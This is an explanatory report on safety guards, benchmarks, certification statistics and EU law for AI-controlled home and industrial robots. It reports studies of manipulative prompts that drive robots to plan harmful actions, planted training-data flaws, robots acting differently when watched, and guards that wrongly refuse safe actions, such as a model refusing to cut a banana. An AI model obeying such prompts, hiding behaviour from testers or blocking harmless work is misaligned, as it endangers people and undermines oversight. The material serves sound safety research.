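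The layer also doesn't measure what the robot is holding. A push of 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water, is harmless when a padded palm spreads it over 10 cm², because the pressure is only 1 N/cm². If the robot pushes equally hard with the tip of a knife, over an area of 0.1 mm², the pressure is 10,000 N/cm². The safety controller would record the same force in both cases, and the robot could stay below its speed limit throughout. The controller would also miss the unlit gas burner and the peanuts, and it would register a resident who had fallen and needed help only as a reason to keep the robot away. To prevent these harms, something in the robot has to identify the objects and people around it and predict what is likely to happen next.

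## Safety layers that judge what an action means

A safety layer that keeps a robot from handing a knife to a toddler has to recognise the knife, the child, and the danger of giving one to the other. Researchers call such a layer a guardrail, or guard. It sits between the AI that plans actions and the controllers that move the joints, and it can block an action before the robot starts it.

The guard first needs a description of the scene, which an AI model usually writes from camera images. Here it might list a knife in the gripper, a child of about two beside the table and an adult at the sink. Some relevant facts may not be visible at that moment. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a container whose lid came loose earlier, making some ways of picking it up unsafe.

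The guard then takes the action that the controller proposes, compares it with a set of rules and decides what happens next:

| Decision | When it fits | Example with the knife |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | No rule forbids the action | An adult who is cooking asks for the knife |
| Refuse | The action clearly breaks a rule | The robot plans to give the knife to the toddler |
| Ask a person | Somebody could supply a missing fact | The guard can't tell whose hand is reaching over the counter |
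| Stop | The scene changes after the robot has started | The toddler runs in while the robot is carrying the knife |

Stopping is the hardest of these to get right because the robot may have to finish part of the job before it can safely stand still, as with the pan of hot oil. A guard therefore works better if it vetoes a bad plan before the robot picks anything up.

### Rules in plain language

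The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws, beginning with a ban on harming humans. Roboticists asked in 2009 about building the laws into real robots replied that the laws were in English, which nobody knew how to program. Language models have removed that obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put a list of written rules, which they call a constitution, at the start of an AI model's prompt.

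Most of the rules were generated from pictures. An AI model is given a photograph of an ordinary home or office and proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator then edits the photograph to include it. The first model writes good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with a rule that would prevent the bad ones. One such rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Software merges thousands of these rules into a shorter list, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with an earlier one.

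In a further step, a language model describes a situation in which obeying a rule would do harm, amends the rule to allow for it, and repeats the process. Asimov's first law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from cutting into a patient, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead. This helps the patient but makes the rule harder to check. Whether a robot minimised harm is harder to judge than whether it cut somebody, because the judgement requires predicting what would have happened otherwise.

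The model checks whether an instruction breaks a rule in the constitution, using an image and a description of the situation. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified this as a violation. Its output described an unattended stove as a fire hazard, cited the relevant rule and included a suggestion to turn off the stove first. An engineer can later read this output to see which rule to change.

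Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. The score is the share of the model's verdicts that match people's. They repeated the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still obey its constitution. This imitates a model whose values have gone wrong.

| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal test | Good and bad swapped | Average |
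|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The 84.3% in the last row is the highest average of all 339 constitutions. On the normal test, that constitution scored only about four points higher than no rules, so most of the benefit came when the model's own values were unreliable. The comparison also slightly disadvantages the model without rules, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, because it was given a vaguer question. Choosing the best of 339 constitutions on one set of questions also tends to inflate the winning score.

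The winning constitution is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. A robot would need extra time to process it at every check, and few owners would read it. The version with 32 rules is 24 times shorter and scores only two points lower.

The benchmark also covers preferences, so a disagreement with the human label doesn't always mean danger. Some of the errors in a live demonstration were harmless. The model correctly rejected using a knife on a hand, but it also rejected cutting a banana, because it classified the banana as fragile, and cutting an egg, because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the egg a moral question on which people differ, and they recommend that people review and edit a constitution before using it.

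### Rules that a program can check

A model that reads a constitution makes the final decision itself, and nobody can prove that it will decide correctly. RoboGuard, the system presented in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), leaves that decision to an ordinary program. It is one of the two older systems that SafeGate outperformed on household commands.

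The designer supplies a few general rules and a list of the functions the robot can carry out, such as "go to". As the robot works, it builds a map of the places and objects around it. A language model uses the rules and the map to write constraints in temporal logic, a notation for specifying what must happen and in what order. This model never receives the user's instruction, so the user cannot manipulate it directly.

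Suppose the rule is "do not harm people", the map shows a toddler in the hallway, and the robot is holding a pan of hot oil. The model might write:

¬goto(hallway) U put_down(pan)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the robot may not enter the hallway until it has put down the pan. If the model writes several constraints φ₁ to φₙ, all of them must hold at once:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

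A program turns the combined constraint into a small state machine and uses it to check the robot's plan one action at a time. The plan "go to the hallway, put down the pan" fails at its first action, while "put down the pan, go to the hallway" passes. If a plan fails, the program substitutes one that satisfies the constraints.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this program never approves a plan that breaks the constraints. But if the language model omits a constraint about the hallway, the program will approve the dangerous plan, and the proof will still hold. The map is just as important. In one trial with a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard wrote no constraint about people until the robot found someone and added them to the map. It then blocked a collision, but it would not have protected a person the sensors missed.

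The simulated tests covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, with ten wordings of each in three environments. The strongest manipulative prompts made the unguarded robot plan something harmful in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard reduced that to 2.3% while still letting the robot do all the safe tasks. The rate of harmful plans rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal workings. On the real robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests.

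The remaining failures came from missing or wrong constraints, especially where an object's meaning was subtle. In some scenes, the model had to treat a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. In a separate comparison, removing step-by-step reasoning raised the failure rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

However, RoboGuard did much worse in the SafeGate tests. The two benchmarks contain different commands, and for their own tests Ravichandran and colleagues had given RoboGuard only three rules, covering privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. A guard's success rate in one test is a poor guide to how it will handle other kinds of hazards.

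### A check on role, body and authority

Whether a command is safe can depend on the robot's job and who gives the order. Divya Garikapati's *AGI Robotics Safety and Alignment Framework* proposes a guard for robots that change jobs, for example from moving boxes in a warehouse to looking after someone at home. The guard runs each command through a chain of checks before the robot acts.

As an illustration, suppose somebody in a care home tells the robot to lift a resident out of bed:

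| What the framework checks | Question about this command |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Has the designer approved the robot for use in care homes? |
| Role | Is it working as a caregiver now, or still as a warehouse mover? |
| Body | Can its arms safely support a person of this weight? |
| Environment | Is there a clear space beside the bed, with nobody in the way? |
| User's authority | Is the speaker a nurse, or a visitor? |

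Some of these checks can be very reliable. The robot can look up its own load limit, and a nurse can log in with a badge. Others depend on perception, since the robot has to estimate the resident's weight and notice the drip attached to her arm. Somebody also has to define each role and domain in advance, and a role such as "caregiver" is nearly as open-ended as the list of household tasks.

Garikapati writes that the framework should scale to AGI controlling many kinds of robots. The framework is a published design, and its abstract reports no test on a robot or in simulation. The idea of checking authority is useful at any level of AI, because neither of the other guards includes a settled method for determining whose permission counts.

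### How well models recognise danger

All of these guards depend on an AI model that understands physical danger. The second version of the ASIMOV benchmark, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), measures this understanding more directly than the first. Many of its questions draw on reports from about 100 US hospitals. In one case, a three-year-old had put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, judge how severe it could be, and predict whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

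The results below come from leading models of September 2025, which their developers have since replaced.

| What the model had to do | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenes | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
| Predict how an action would change the risk | The same scenes | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | The same scenes | 66% correct for the top models |
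| Find the last moment to prevent an injury | 287 short videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average |
| Point only to objects the robot can safely handle | 164 images with a stated limit | Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at naming a danger than at predicting how an action would affect it, but a safety layer has to make that prediction. They also did worse with videos than with written descriptions, with a gap in accuracy of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. A robot gets most of its information from cameras, so the scores for written scenes overstate how well the models would do on a robot. A safety layer also has to work quickly, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 m in 0.75 seconds.

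The last row covers the physical limits of the robot's own body. In a typical example, each arm could carry 10 kg, and the model had to pick out suitable objects from a picture. In another, the robot had a simple clamp that could not hold anything that would swing out of its grip, and all the leading models chose an unsafe place to grasp the object. The models seemed to be less accurate about what a particular gripper can hold than about how people get hurt.

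Small models generally scored lower than large ones. Jindal and colleagues think this gap is especially important because a robot or a pair of smart glasses needs a fast model that is always running. A more capable guard model in a data centre would recognise more hazards, but its answer might arrive too late.

A model may recognise that an instruction is dangerous and still follow it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several older tests of simulated household robots. In SafeAgentBench, from 2024, the robots refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE, from 2025, even models that were good at perceiving hazards almost never refused. In IS-Bench, prompting the models to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

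When a test checks for danger also affects the result. IS-Bench has 161 scenarios, and some of its safety conditions apply only when the job is over. *EMBGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for household robots, uses only the conditions that must hold immediately before an action. This is stricter for some hazards, because a robot that leaves a puddle on the floor for ten minutes and then mops it up would pass a check at the end.

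Newer tests try to determine whether a model understands a hazard or has merely learned when to refuse. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that rule-following and yes-or-no questions can't settle this. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time.

### What Google DeepMind claims, and what it forbids

Google DeepMind combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards rather than relying on any one of them. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the 1.5 generation of the company's robot models, compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up.

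Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for the small VLA that runs on the robot, recommends a similar arrangement. An embodied reasoning model provides semantic safety, low-level controllers handle collisions, balance and force, and each robot has functional safety equipment suited to its hardware. The company has evaluated this VLA mainly on stationary two-armed robots. According to the card, the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control are outside its current scope.

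In July 2026 the company introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, for the reasoning model that supervises a VLA. Parada explains that it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026) add in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it tests how well the model monitors its surroundings. These tasks are closer to a guard's actual work than answering questions about hospital reports. Neither announcement gives a score for the benchmark, and both refer readers to a separate safety technical report.

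Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They add that after ER 2 stopped a humanoid for a person, the robot resumed work only once the area was clear. A separate test required ER 2 to find the exact moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3% accurate, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds.

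Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work. This includes healthcare, transport and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A kitchen with a toddler and a pan of hot oil would fit that description. Google DeepMind also says the 1.5 models' ability to stop when someone approaches is research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

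A developer can improve a model's safety and still warn people not to depend on it, but the warning limits what a robot maker can claim. The maker may add ER 2 as an extra check. However, if its safety assessment depends on ER 2 to keep knives away from children, the maker is using the model for a purpose the developer forbids.

### When the guard has to know as much as the robot

A guard for a generalist robot may have to be what Sinha and colleagues call a "safety generalist", with knowledge of everything from blueberries to bleach. At present, only a large general model has knowledge that broad. But engineers want a guard because they can't verify the large general model that controls the robot, and a guard that is also a large general model has the same problem.

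The safety layer has a narrower job than the robot, which helps a little. It only has to judge actions, not carry out tasks such as tying a knot or planning a dinner. Engineers can test it on thousands of recorded scenes without endangering anybody, and they can design it to lean towards refusing in uncertain cases.

A guard that leans towards refusal can block far more safe actions than harmful ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a robot proposes 1,000 actions a day, and one in 10,000 would hurt somebody. Its guard catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly refuses 1% of the safe ones. The guard would block a harmful action about once every ten days and miss one about every 200 days. It would also refuse around ten safe actions a day, so about 99 out of 100 refusals would be mistakes. A family that can override the guard would probably get into the habit of doing so.

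A more serious problem is that the planner and the guard can share blind spots, so one weakness could make both fail. RoboGuard used the same model, GPT-4o, for both. Google DeepMind's arrangement goes further. The reasoning model that supervises the VLA also makes the plan, so it could approve its own mistakes.

Using another company's robot model may not solve this if both companies built their models on the same general model. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot model can inherit hidden flaws from its underlying language model, including flaws someone planted in the training data. Robot makers often can't inspect that data.

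A guard may also approve a harmless-sounding step that the robot then carries out unsafely. RoboGuard and the constitution both check steps such as "pick up the bag of chips". Sinha and colleagues use this example to show how a robot can follow an acceptable plan and still crush the chips. If the step is "pass the knife to the cook", the guard cannot determine from the words whether the VLA will hold out the handle or the point.

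### Ways to make the guard easier to trust

The most obvious remedy is to separate the safety check from the controller. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a physically independent module that checks every instruction from the main AI or a remote operator before it reaches the robot's body. They have not built it, and they stress that it would need trustworthy camera images. No constitution will help if the module's only information about a parcel is what the user says is inside.

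A simpler check by a second model was tested on seven dangerous commands to a self-driving car, assuming that the main AI was already compromised. The second model caught all seven with the best settings, and five with no constitution or special prompting. The best result is encouraging, but with only seven commands, a model that misses up to about a third of such commands could also have caught them all.

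Hiding the user's words from a second copy of the same model makes that copy harder to manipulate, which is probably why RoboGuard did well with GPT-4o as both planner and guard. But this gives less protection against gaps in the model's training. If GPT-4o doesn't associate an object with danger, a second copy won't either. A model with different training might, and an engineer can measure how much it adds. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 2,000 hazardous scenes. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same scene only about five times. If they share 80 misses, the second model adds very little, because it catches only 20 of the 100 scenes the first one missed.

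A safety layer that enforces only narrow vetoes does not need to be a generalist. An engineer could forbid the robot to bring a blade within a metre of a child, whatever the instruction. The safety layer then has to recognise only blades and children, and the engineer can test it on thousands of pictures of both. Jindal and colleagues cite US figures showing that most preventable deaths happen at home. A few dozen such rules could cover many of the usual causes.

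The rules will sometimes be too strict, for example when a twelve-year-old is learning to chop onions. They will also miss situations their designers didn't foresee, and a more capable robot will encounter more of these. Narrow vetoes like these rules are still the best candidates for a guard that an assessor could approve, because their errors are easy to define and count.

Asking a person works well when they know something the robot can't see, such as a visitor's allergy, but less well when the toddler is already running towards the pan. Sinha and colleagues caution that too many requests can overwhelm people, cause delays and remove much of the point of having an autonomous robot. If the guard asked instead of refusing, it would ask about ten unnecessary questions a day, based on the calculation above.

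The robot also has to detect when it should ask. A model that has never linked blueberries with choking will register no uncertainty about serving them, so the robot won't ask. The person may also give a bad answer, either by mistake or because they gave the harmful command in the first place, in which case a check on authority would help.

The remaining option is to make the controller itself safe, so the guard has less to catch. This can take surprisingly little extra training data. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini Robotics model on 200 more images, each with a stated limit and a worked example of how to reason about it. The model then broke fewer limits than any of the leading models they compared it with, and it was no worse at pointing to objects. However, the training and test images came from the same process, so the improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen.

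Training a controller to propose fewer harmful actions is useful whatever guard is in place. In the earlier calculation, halving the harmful proposals would halve the number the guard misses, provided the rest are no harder to recognise. But training provides no independent check on its own mistakes, and the next update can undo it. Sermanet and colleagues make a related argument for written constitutions, even when a model already has good common sense. Models differ in what they have learned, and a written rule gives all of them, including small ones, a common standard that people can read and change.

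### What a better general model would change

A more general model would probably improve every guard described here. It should recognise more hazards from video, understand what a particular gripper can hold, and refuse fewer harmless actions. It could also ask better questions, because it would work out more of the answers for itself. The models that scored 66% and 74% in September 2025 are already out of date, so treating their scores as a ceiling would be unwise.

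Better average scores wouldn't rule out mistakes that the controller and the guard share, and the guard would still miss anything its cameras can't see.

The benchmarks are too small, and their scenes too clear-cut, to reveal rare errors. Jindal and colleagues removed the scenes on which their human raters disagreed, which makes the scoring fairer but leaves out many of the cases where a robot would most need judgement. Of the 319 actions in their written test, only 41 made an injury more likely. A model that caught all 41 could still miss up to about 7% of such actions in use.

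## Proving a robot safe when its AI can be replaced

A large fleet in daily use might reveal the rare errors that benchmarks miss, if the AI stays the same for long enough. But manufacturers expect to replace the AI often, and each time they do, some of their evidence no longer applies to the robot.

### What a certificate covers

A safety certificate applies to a product in a stated configuration. For the disc-stacking arm, that means a particular arm, brakes, scanner and safety program, used as the manual describes. When a new AI model is installed in the same body, much of what the assessor examined stays the same, so the certificate still has some value. The table sorts example evidence for a home robot by what the evidence depends on.

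| Evidence | What it depends on | After a new model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The arm can't push harder than 150 N | Motors and gears | Still valid |
| The stop function meets performance level d | Scanner, wiring and safety program | Still valid if the update can't alter them |
| The robot stops within 25 cm from 1 m/s | Brakes, floor and load | Valid for the loads the engineers tested |
| People need the stop about once in 100 hours | Where and how the AI drives | Needs measuring again |
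| The robot stays upright when someone bumps it | Legs and balancing software | Needs testing again if the balancing has changed |
| The robot won't hand a knife to a toddler | The AI | Needs testing again |
| The hazard analysis covers the robot's tasks | What the AI will attempt | Needs revising if the AI attempts new tasks |

The stop function keeps its performance level when the AI model is replaced, but level d may no longer be enough if the robot works in busier rooms with the new model.

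In *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, Reichwein (2026) points out that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 dropped the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can confirm the safety of an application but not of a robot by itself. A general controller creates new applications faster than anyone can assess them. Writing about a single Google DeepMind model that runs three different robot configurations, Reichwein argues that the model's weights can move to a new body in an afternoon, but "the safety case does not move at all". His company has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument is also too strong for a robot that gets a new model but keeps its body, since its brakes stay the same.

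### Three million hours

A manufacturer might want to show by testing alone that a new model causes a dangerous event less than once in a million hours. That rate is the upper limit for performance level d, but performance levels grade safety functions, not learned behaviour, so it is only a reference point here.

If dangerous events happen at a steady rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, a robot right at the limit must have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

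e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

With λ at 10⁻⁶ per hour, T is about 3 million hours. One robot running around the clock would need about 340 years to accumulate that many hours, and 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would need 188 days. For level e, the same fleet would need about five years.

These figures assume that no dangerous event happens during the test. If one does, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. A good robot can also fail the test through bad luck. If its true rate is one dangerous event in 2 million hours, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing the 3 million hours without one.

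Suppose the manufacturer replaces the model every month and can't count hours from the old one. The table shows what a month without failures would prove.

| Robots working 16 hours a day | Hours in 30 days | What a month without a dangerous event shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48,000 | Less than one event in 16,000 hours |
| 1,000 | 480,000 | Less than one event in 160,000 hours |
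| 6,250 | 3,000,000 | Less than one event in 1 million hours |
| 10,000 | 4,800,000 | Less than one event in 1.6 million hours |

Showing that twelve models a year are safe would take 36 million event-free hours, because the count restarts with each new model. A fleet of 1,000 robots works only 5.8 million hours a year, about a sixth of that. With 10,000 robots, the manufacturer would reach the target for each model after 19 days and could use the result for 11 days before the next update. During those 19 days, 10,000 households would be living with a model that nobody had yet shown to be safe.

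Even a small update can justify discarding all the old hours. Retraining a neural network may change millions of weights at once, and nobody can trace the effects as an engineer can when changing one line of a safety PLC's program. The manufacturer can compare the two models on the same tests, but rare errors are the ones this comparison is most likely to miss.

Even 3 million hours would be good evidence only if they resembled later use. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must sample situations at random from the way people will really use the system and judge every outcome correctly. A general robot's real use depends on what its owners ask for, which expands as the robot improves. If they start asking a robot that folds towels to fry food, a million hours of folding give little information about whether it will fry safely.

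### How aircraft makers manage with less testing

Aircraft makers must limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing one system for that long would take about 115,000 years, and that testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Aircraft still meet the limit because their makers also examine the design closely enough to be confident that it has few or no faults.

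This confidence greatly increases how much engineers can conclude from a test. If they know nothing else about a system, n hours without a failure give it about an even chance of running for another n hours without one. If they are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, the same test result makes another 10n failure-free hours likely under Bloomfield and Rushby's method. On that basis, 300,000 failure-free hours of testing would support a forecast of 3 million more, and 1,000 robots could finish the test in 19 days.

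The manufacturer can also build confidence over the product's lifetime in stages. When few units are in use, it only needs confidence about their first year, and experience from that year supports a forecast for the larger fleet in the next. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. It relies on the future resembling the past, and they list software updates among the changes the manufacturer must account for.

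A manufacturer can claim the tenfold credit for a safety PLC, since an engineer can understand its whole program. Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone can currently claim it for a neural network, because developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. Their approach, which they call the dependability perspective, puts as little trust as possible in the AI and surrounds it with simpler systems that engineers can check. They contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to make the AI itself reliable enough through training, guardrails and examination.

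One of their rules is especially hard to meet with a general controller. Engineers must show that anything in the system that its requirements didn't call for has no unacceptable effect. Their example is a software library that a developer installs for a few trigonometric functions, although it contains many others. A general model that a manufacturer installs to fold laundry might also know how to light a stove, pick a lock and mix cleaning products, and a more general model would have more of these extra abilities.

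### Simulation, staged release and monitoring

Simulation is a quick way to collect hours. A thousand simulated robots running at ten times normal speed would reach 3 million hours in under two weeks, without putting anyone at risk. Sinha and colleagues consider this kind of offline evaluation unavoidable for a general robot, because testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe, slow and expensive.

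But the result covers only what the simulator contains. If one in ten dangerous events comes from something its designers left out, such as a wet patch in front of the fridge, three million perfect hours would give no information about those events. Learned simulators, which generate scenes with a neural network, have the same weakness because they predict poorly in situations missing from their training data. For now, simulation is better for finding faults than for proving that few remain. Sinha and colleagues want better statistical methods for combining many imperfect simulated tests with a few real ones.

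Staged release limits how many people a bad model can hurt. The manufacturer might send the update to 100 robots for a week, then to 1,000, then to everyone. At 16 hours a day, the first stage gives 11,200 hours of operation. If no dangerous event occurs in that time, the manufacturer can rule out a rate higher than about one per 3,700 hours. The first stage would therefore catch frequent dangerous failures but not rare ones. If the manufacturer knew nothing else about the model, a first stage with no dangerous events would give only about a 9% chance of none in a stage with ten times as many operating hours.

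People in the first stage of bootstrapping take more of the risk, which is partly why Koopman objects to the practice. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that it is ethically sound if the evidence supports adequate safety at every stage, which again requires confidence in the design before release. A toddler in the home can't consent to the risk, even if the adults agree to try a new model early.

Monitoring robots in service can't show in advance that a model is safe, but it can quickly measure how often people need the safety functions. Suppose they need a robot's stop once in 100 hours, and the stop fails once in 100,000 demands. If the failures are independent of the situation, the rate of dangerous events is:

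1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

A fleet of 1,000 robots would record about 160 such demands a day. If a new model doubled that to 320, the manufacturer would notice within a day or two. Dangerous events would then occur once in 5 million hours, still within the yardstick. The manufacturer could decide in advance to withdraw any model that needs the stop more than once in 10 hours, because at that frequency dangerous events would reach once in a million hours.

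This method reuses the stop's failure rate, which takes a long time to establish but stays the same after the update. Only the demand rate has to be measured again, and that takes days. But the method covers only harms that the stop can prevent, so the count of demands wouldn't include serving peanuts to an allergic guest. It also fails if the new model drives the robot into the scanner's blind spots, where the stop doesn't work and the scanner doesn't record the demand.

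Records from ordinary use may also reveal behaviour that tests miss. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot might act differently when people are watching, as they usually are during a test. They recommend evaluating robots continuously, as developers already do with self-driving cars, and measuring minor and severe failures separately.

Aviation shows what effective monitoring requires. Airlines and manufacturers report incidents promptly, investigators look for causes, and the US regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the repairs are imperfect. A robot maker could go back to the previous AI model overnight, much more easily than an aircraft can be repaired. But the maker would first have to learn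 of the incident, and a family might not report a near miss with a pan.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Suppose the main claim is that a wheeled home robot is safe enough to carry hot liquids near children. The manufacturer might divide it as follows:

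| Smaller claim | Evidence | Does a new AI model undermine it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never exceeds 0.5 m/s with a hot load | A heat sensor in the gripper and a limit in the safety controller | No, if the update can't change either |
| At that speed, it can stop without spilling | Tests with full pans | No, for the same pans and grip |
| It puts the pan down out of a child's reach | Trials in 50 kitchens | Yes |
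| It doesn't carry hot liquids in any other way | Review of the tasks it will accept | Yes |

Laying out the safety case this way shows the manufacturer which tests to repeat after an update. It also exposes assumptions that are easy to miss. For example, a new model might make the robot hold the pan by its rim, and the spill tests would no longer apply.

A manufacturer can write a persuasive safety case from weak evidence, because structuring the argument adds no evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to challenge each step with counterarguments before accepting it. These reviews take time and skill, and a manufacturer that updates its robots monthly would need one every month.

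The manufacturer could avoid most of that work by claiming only what the fixed safety layers guarantee, such as a top speed of 1 m/s. Reichwein recommends this approach, arguing that the layer that refuses an action must have fixed limits and do no interpreting. Of two hypothetical machines that pick up goods, he says the only one fit to sell is the one that succeeds 97% of the time and never crushes a hand. The other succeeds 99.9% of the time but occasionally does something irreversible.

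He is right about the two machines, but a kitchen has many hazards that fixed limits don't cover. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards need AI to perceive their surroundings, and they expect most designs to combine the two perspectives. A manufacturer that certifies only the speed limit makes an honest claim, but buyers may take it to mean that the robot is safe with children.

### What European law requires

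*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the main rules for machines sold in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. A manufacturer must assess the machine, compile technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. If the machine isn't in a listed higher-risk category, the manufacturer may do the whole assessment itself. Household appliances are exempt where the EU's electrical or radio rules cover them, but it isn't obvious whether a home humanoid would count as a household appliance.

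The rules for later changes depend on the term "substantial modification", which expressly includes changes made by digital means. A change qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk
- it makes certain protective measures necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength

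Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess the machine again. On a literal reading, the result for a new AI model depends heavily on who installs it:

| Who installs the new model | Result |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer, under an update plan it made before the sale | Not a substantial modification, because the manufacturer planned it |
| A warehouse company, using another developer's model | A substantial modification if it meets the other two conditions, and the warehouse company then has the manufacturer's duties |
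| A parent, on the family's own robot | The parent does not take on the manufacturer's duties |

The manufacturer can't entirely ignore its own updates. The European Union defines a machine's lifetime to include digital modifications that the manufacturer foresees, which suggests that the original assessment should allow for them. Robots that leave the factory with the new model must also meet the safety requirements with that model installed. But a company can plan in 2027 to send updates without knowing what its 2030 model will be able to do. The definition doesn't specify how much the manufacturer must have foreseen, so it would be very hard to apply to an update that takes a robot from doing laundry to doing any household task.

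The condition about protective measures leaves another gap, because an unplanned update could make a robot more dangerous without counting as a substantial modification. For example, a robot with a new model might serve peanuts to an allergic guest, and neither a guard nor a stronger frame would prevent that.

The Machinery Regulation is stricter about AI that performs safety functions. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that need assessment by an outside body, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Intertek (2025) interprets this to include behaviour that a system learned in training and no longer changes, as well as systems that keep learning after sale. On that reading, a neural network that detects people and triggers a stop would need outside assessment even if its weights were fixed. The general controller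 would not need it merely because it uses AI. The law would therefore require closer scrutiny of the safety component than of the controller that endangers people, which fits the dependability perspective as long as the safety component can prevent the harm.

### The AI Act's new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets extra duties for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cited delays in standards and in setting up national authorities.

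Under the same amendment, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale. These must apply by 2 August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation could be in force without them for up to 18 months.

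Their effect on a general controller may depend on whether it counts as a safety component. The amended AI Act defines safety components as those that perform a safety function and those whose malfunction endangers people or property. The amendment's explanatory text excludes AI intended solely for automation or convenience from the first group. A robot maker might describe its controller that way, but the controller would still seem to belong in the second group if a malfunction could make the robot pour hot oil on somebody.

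The AI Act also exempts high-risk systems already on sale before its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Replacing a narrow controller with a general one would seem to be such a change. For robots, a significant design change would be a better trigger than substantial modification, because it applies whether or not the manufacturer planned the change. But the Commission has not yet decided how its machinery requirements will apply to robots already in use.

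### Standards for AI in safety functions

Standards are supposed to turn these legal duties into engineering methods. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), describes risk factors and available methods. IBF Solutions calls it the first basis for developing and controlling safety functions that use AI. An earlier report, from 2021, covers machine learning and ISO 12100.

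A planned technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would go further by setting requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists three uses that its first part will cover: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI that helps engineers design or check safety functions. Digit 5's detection of people falls under the first use, and a robot with a safety PLC falls under the second. The third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* series, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

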